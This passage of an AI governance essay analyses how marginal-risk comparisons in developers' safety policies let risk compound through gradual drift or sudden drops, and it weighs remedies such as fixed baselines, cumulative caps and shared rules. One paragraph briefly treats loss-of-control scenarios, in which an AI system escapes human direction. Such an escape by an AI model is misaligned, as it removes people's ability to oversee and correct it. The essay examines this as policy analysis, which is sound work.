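|---|---|---|
| One developer, compared with its own previous model | 1.2 times the start | 2.1 times |
| Four developers, each compared with its own previous model | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| Four developers, each compared with the newest model from any of them | 2.1 times | 21 times |

In the last row, every release raises the allowance for the next developer, so four companies go through 32 steps instead of eight in four years. These figures are a worst case, since some releases will add less than 10% and defences may improve. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It accepts that comparing a new model with other models can be useful, but calls it a "slippery slope"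 to decide on open-weight releases by comparing each one with the developer's previous one.

Steps this small are also very hard to measure. If 20% of novices succeed at a task with the old model and 22% with the new one, a trial needs about 6,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After eight increases of the same proportion, the success rate is about 43%, and a trial comparing the newest model with the original needs only about 60 people in each group. A developer that saves its original baseline can therefore detect the total rise with a small trial, even if it could not detect any of the individual steps.

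A percentage limit also allows larger increases as the risk grows. If the starting risk is 100 expected deaths a year and the limit is 10%, the first release may add 10 deaths and the eighth may add 19. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A limit of 10 extra deaths per release would bring the total to 180 after eight releases instead of 214, but the total could still keep rising with every further release.

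### Gradual drift and sudden drops

Williams and colleagues distinguish two ways comparisons with competitors can erode safety standards. In gradual drift, each company reasonably judges that its own contribution is small, and the total rises without anyone noticing. In a sudden drop, one company releases a poorly protected model and the others quickly weaken their own safeguards to avoid losing business.

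The sudden drop can be much larger than the gradual drift. Suppose four companies have filters that let through 5% of harmful requests, and a fifth releases an equally capable model that lets through 60%. If the four only had to stay somewhat safer than the fifth, they could all relax their filters to let through 55%. The share of harmful requests that get through would rise elevenfold in a few months, whereas drift at 10% a release would take about 25 releases to do the same. OpenAI's policy similarly requires its safeguards to remain stronger than the competitor's. That condition alone would still let OpenAI become nearly as unsafe as the competitor, so preventing this depends mostly on the policy's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase.

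A drop might begin even before anyone releases a dangerous model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

The increase may also be hard to reverse. If the fifth company improves its filters, OpenAI's condition would require OpenAI to improve its own. But the condition doesn't cover a competitor withdrawing its model altogether, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

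Outsiders are more likely to notice a sudden drop, especially if companies announce when they relax safeguards, as OpenAI has promised to do. Williams and colleagues expect any public backlash against gradual drift to be slower. But they think a sudden drop could still happen unless a government or regulator can intervene.

### The objection to relative reasoning

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects the whole approach. In *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, he argues that thinking about marginal risk excuses behaviour that nobody should accept. He imagines a laboratory that works on viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that its conduct wouldn't become acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless. He grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that most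 people would accept it from someone who puts everybody's life at risk. He also thinks companies should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and that a policy based on marginal risk makes their failure to agree seem normal.

The laboratory example is persuasive, but a correct calculation of marginal risk wouldn't excuse the laboratory either. One laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two independent ones have a 21.4% chance. The second adds 10 percentage points, almost as much as it would alone. A developer's contribution looks small only when the risks overlap, meaning that another developer would have caused the same disaster anyway.

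A commenter on the post described a case in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The first developer to build one decides the outcome for everyone, because a safe system would prevent later dangerous ones.

| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
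|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The commenter was answering Krueger's claim that, with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. In this example, it is 31 times lower. Krueger agreed that his estimate was naive and added a footnote to the post. His estimate works better when the risks are small. If three developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would add 0.98 percentage points to a total of 2.97%, or almost a third. He also conceded that developers use similar technology, so their systems may all be safe or all be dangerous, in which case one more developer adds less risk. But more developers also mean more competition, which may encourage all of them to take risks.

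The commenter's example corrects Krueger's arithmetic but strengthens his main objection. Each of the three developers can truthfully claim to add only 2.9 points of risk, given what the other two are doing. Three honest assessments of marginal risk would therefore add up to less than 9 points, when the total risk is 89 points. The commenter called the scenario terrible and agreed that ignoring the possibility of coordination is a major problem with such calculations.

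Another commenter objected to the post, saying that people who build advanced AI justify it by the belief that their own involvement improves the odds of a good future, not by marginal risk. Krueger replied that he was criticising the use of marginal risk as an established concept in AI policy, not particular people's reasons for their work. His answer seems right, since several developers' safety policies do rely on marginal risk comparisons.

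### When a fixed baseline asks for too much

A fixed baseline doesn't drift, but it can require safeguards that no longer prevent anything. A capable model gives large uplift compared with the tools of 2021, even if people can already download equally helpful models. A developer may therefore have to keep filters that attackers can avoid by using an open model. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument in its 2025 policy, quoted by Williams and colleagues, that some safeguards protect society effectively only if all the relevant companies provide similar protection.

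This defence is often correct about a particular safeguard, but it doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable. If filters on closed models have become useless because open models have caught up, attackers are more likely to succeed than before, and other measures have to reduce the danger. For example, governments could pay for faster vaccine development or require companies that make DNA to check their orders.

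The defence is weaker for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts from the risk without language models, but notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* favours measuring marginal risk mainly where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, not where it creates a new one. If a developer compares its model's loss-of-control risk only with that of a competitor's model, the baseline is a risk that didn't exist before AI and that perhaps nobody has ever judged acceptable.

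### Reporting both baselines

The easiest remedy is to report results against both a fixed baseline and a moving one. In the compounding example, the report on the eighth release would show a rise of 10% since the previous release and 114% since the start. Anthropic did something like this in its virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, which compared the model with both an earlier model and the internet alone. No developer appears to have promised to report both comparisons for every release.

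Anthropic comes closest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses both overall and marginal risk and explains its decisions to continue development and deployment. Regular reports on overall risk can reveal a gradual increase that separate reports on each model would miss. But readers have to trust Anthropic's own estimate unless an outsider checks it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi notes that the company promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive outside review. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

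### A cap on the total increase

A limit on the risk that each release adds is easy to avoid. Krueger points out that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. If the limit were 5%, a release that added 10% would break it, but two releases that each added 4.9% would not. He suggests that limiting the rate of increase would make more sense, though he hadn't seen anyone propose it. A rate limit would also have to cover the whole industry. If ten companies each raise the total risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% in a month and more than triples in a year.

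A cap on the cumulative increase closes both gaps, provided developers measure it from a fixed starting point. Under a 50% cap, developers could take four steps of 10%, which together multiply the risk by 1.46, but they would need stronger safeguards to offset a fifth. If four companies each counted only their own steps, they could take 16 steps in total and multiply the risk by 4.6 without any company exceeding its cap.

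No developer or regulator appears to have adopted such a cap. *CENTRY* proposed a "risk budget" in November 2026, but that budget sets limits for each component of an AI system, not for a series of releases. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set a limit on the growth in effective compute since the last full assessment, but reaching it triggered a new assessment and did not by itself stop a release.

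*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also proposes triggers for new assessments. It argues that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm an open-weight model will do, because users can later train away its safety protections. A cap for open-weight models would therefore have to count what people have done with old models since their release, as well as what new models add.

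### Periodic assessment of total risk

A regulator could periodically check total risk against an absolute limit instead of limiting each increase. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers model their risks repeatedly and that regulators compare the results with tolerance levels society has set in advance.

Such a limit must specify both a harm and a probability. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum mentions as an example, classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. Suppose a government decides that the chance of AI causing such an event may be at most 1% each year. Four models with independent risks of 0.3% would each be well below the limit, but their combined risk would be about 1.2%. The regulator therefore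 has to apply the limit to all models together and decide which developer must act when the combined risk exceeds it.

The EU Code of Practice goes partway towards an enforceable limit, because developers that sign it must judge whether each model's risks are acceptable. But they assess models one at a time and make the first judgement themselves. Developers' own policies are further from an enforceable limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it reviewed less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and to commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses one.

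### Shared rules

Rules that apply to every developer are the most direct remedy for a sudden drop, because they remove the fear of losing business to a careless competitor. How much enforcement they need depends on why developers take risks. Krueger notes in his LessWrong replies that if a single project is dangerous enough, its developer would probably not want to go ahead. Such developers mainly need reliable assurance that the others will hold back too. If the risk is smaller, each developer may gain by going ahead regardless of what the others do, and only penalties are likely to change that.

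The Frontier Model Forum suggests a modest version, in which developers promise to keep their standards as strict as the industry's current baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. The promise would stop one company from falling behind the rest, but the required standard would still drop if the whole industry became less strict. Preventing that drift requires a common rule with a fixed standard.

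So far, developers have mostly recommended such rules to others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a section of recommendations for industry-wide safety. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that governments need to see whether changing risks call for more safeguards or international coordination. The company expects competitive pressure to increase as AI speeds up AI development, which would make a sudden drop more likely. As of late 2026, no government appears to have set a common baseline or a limit on the combined risk from all developers' models.
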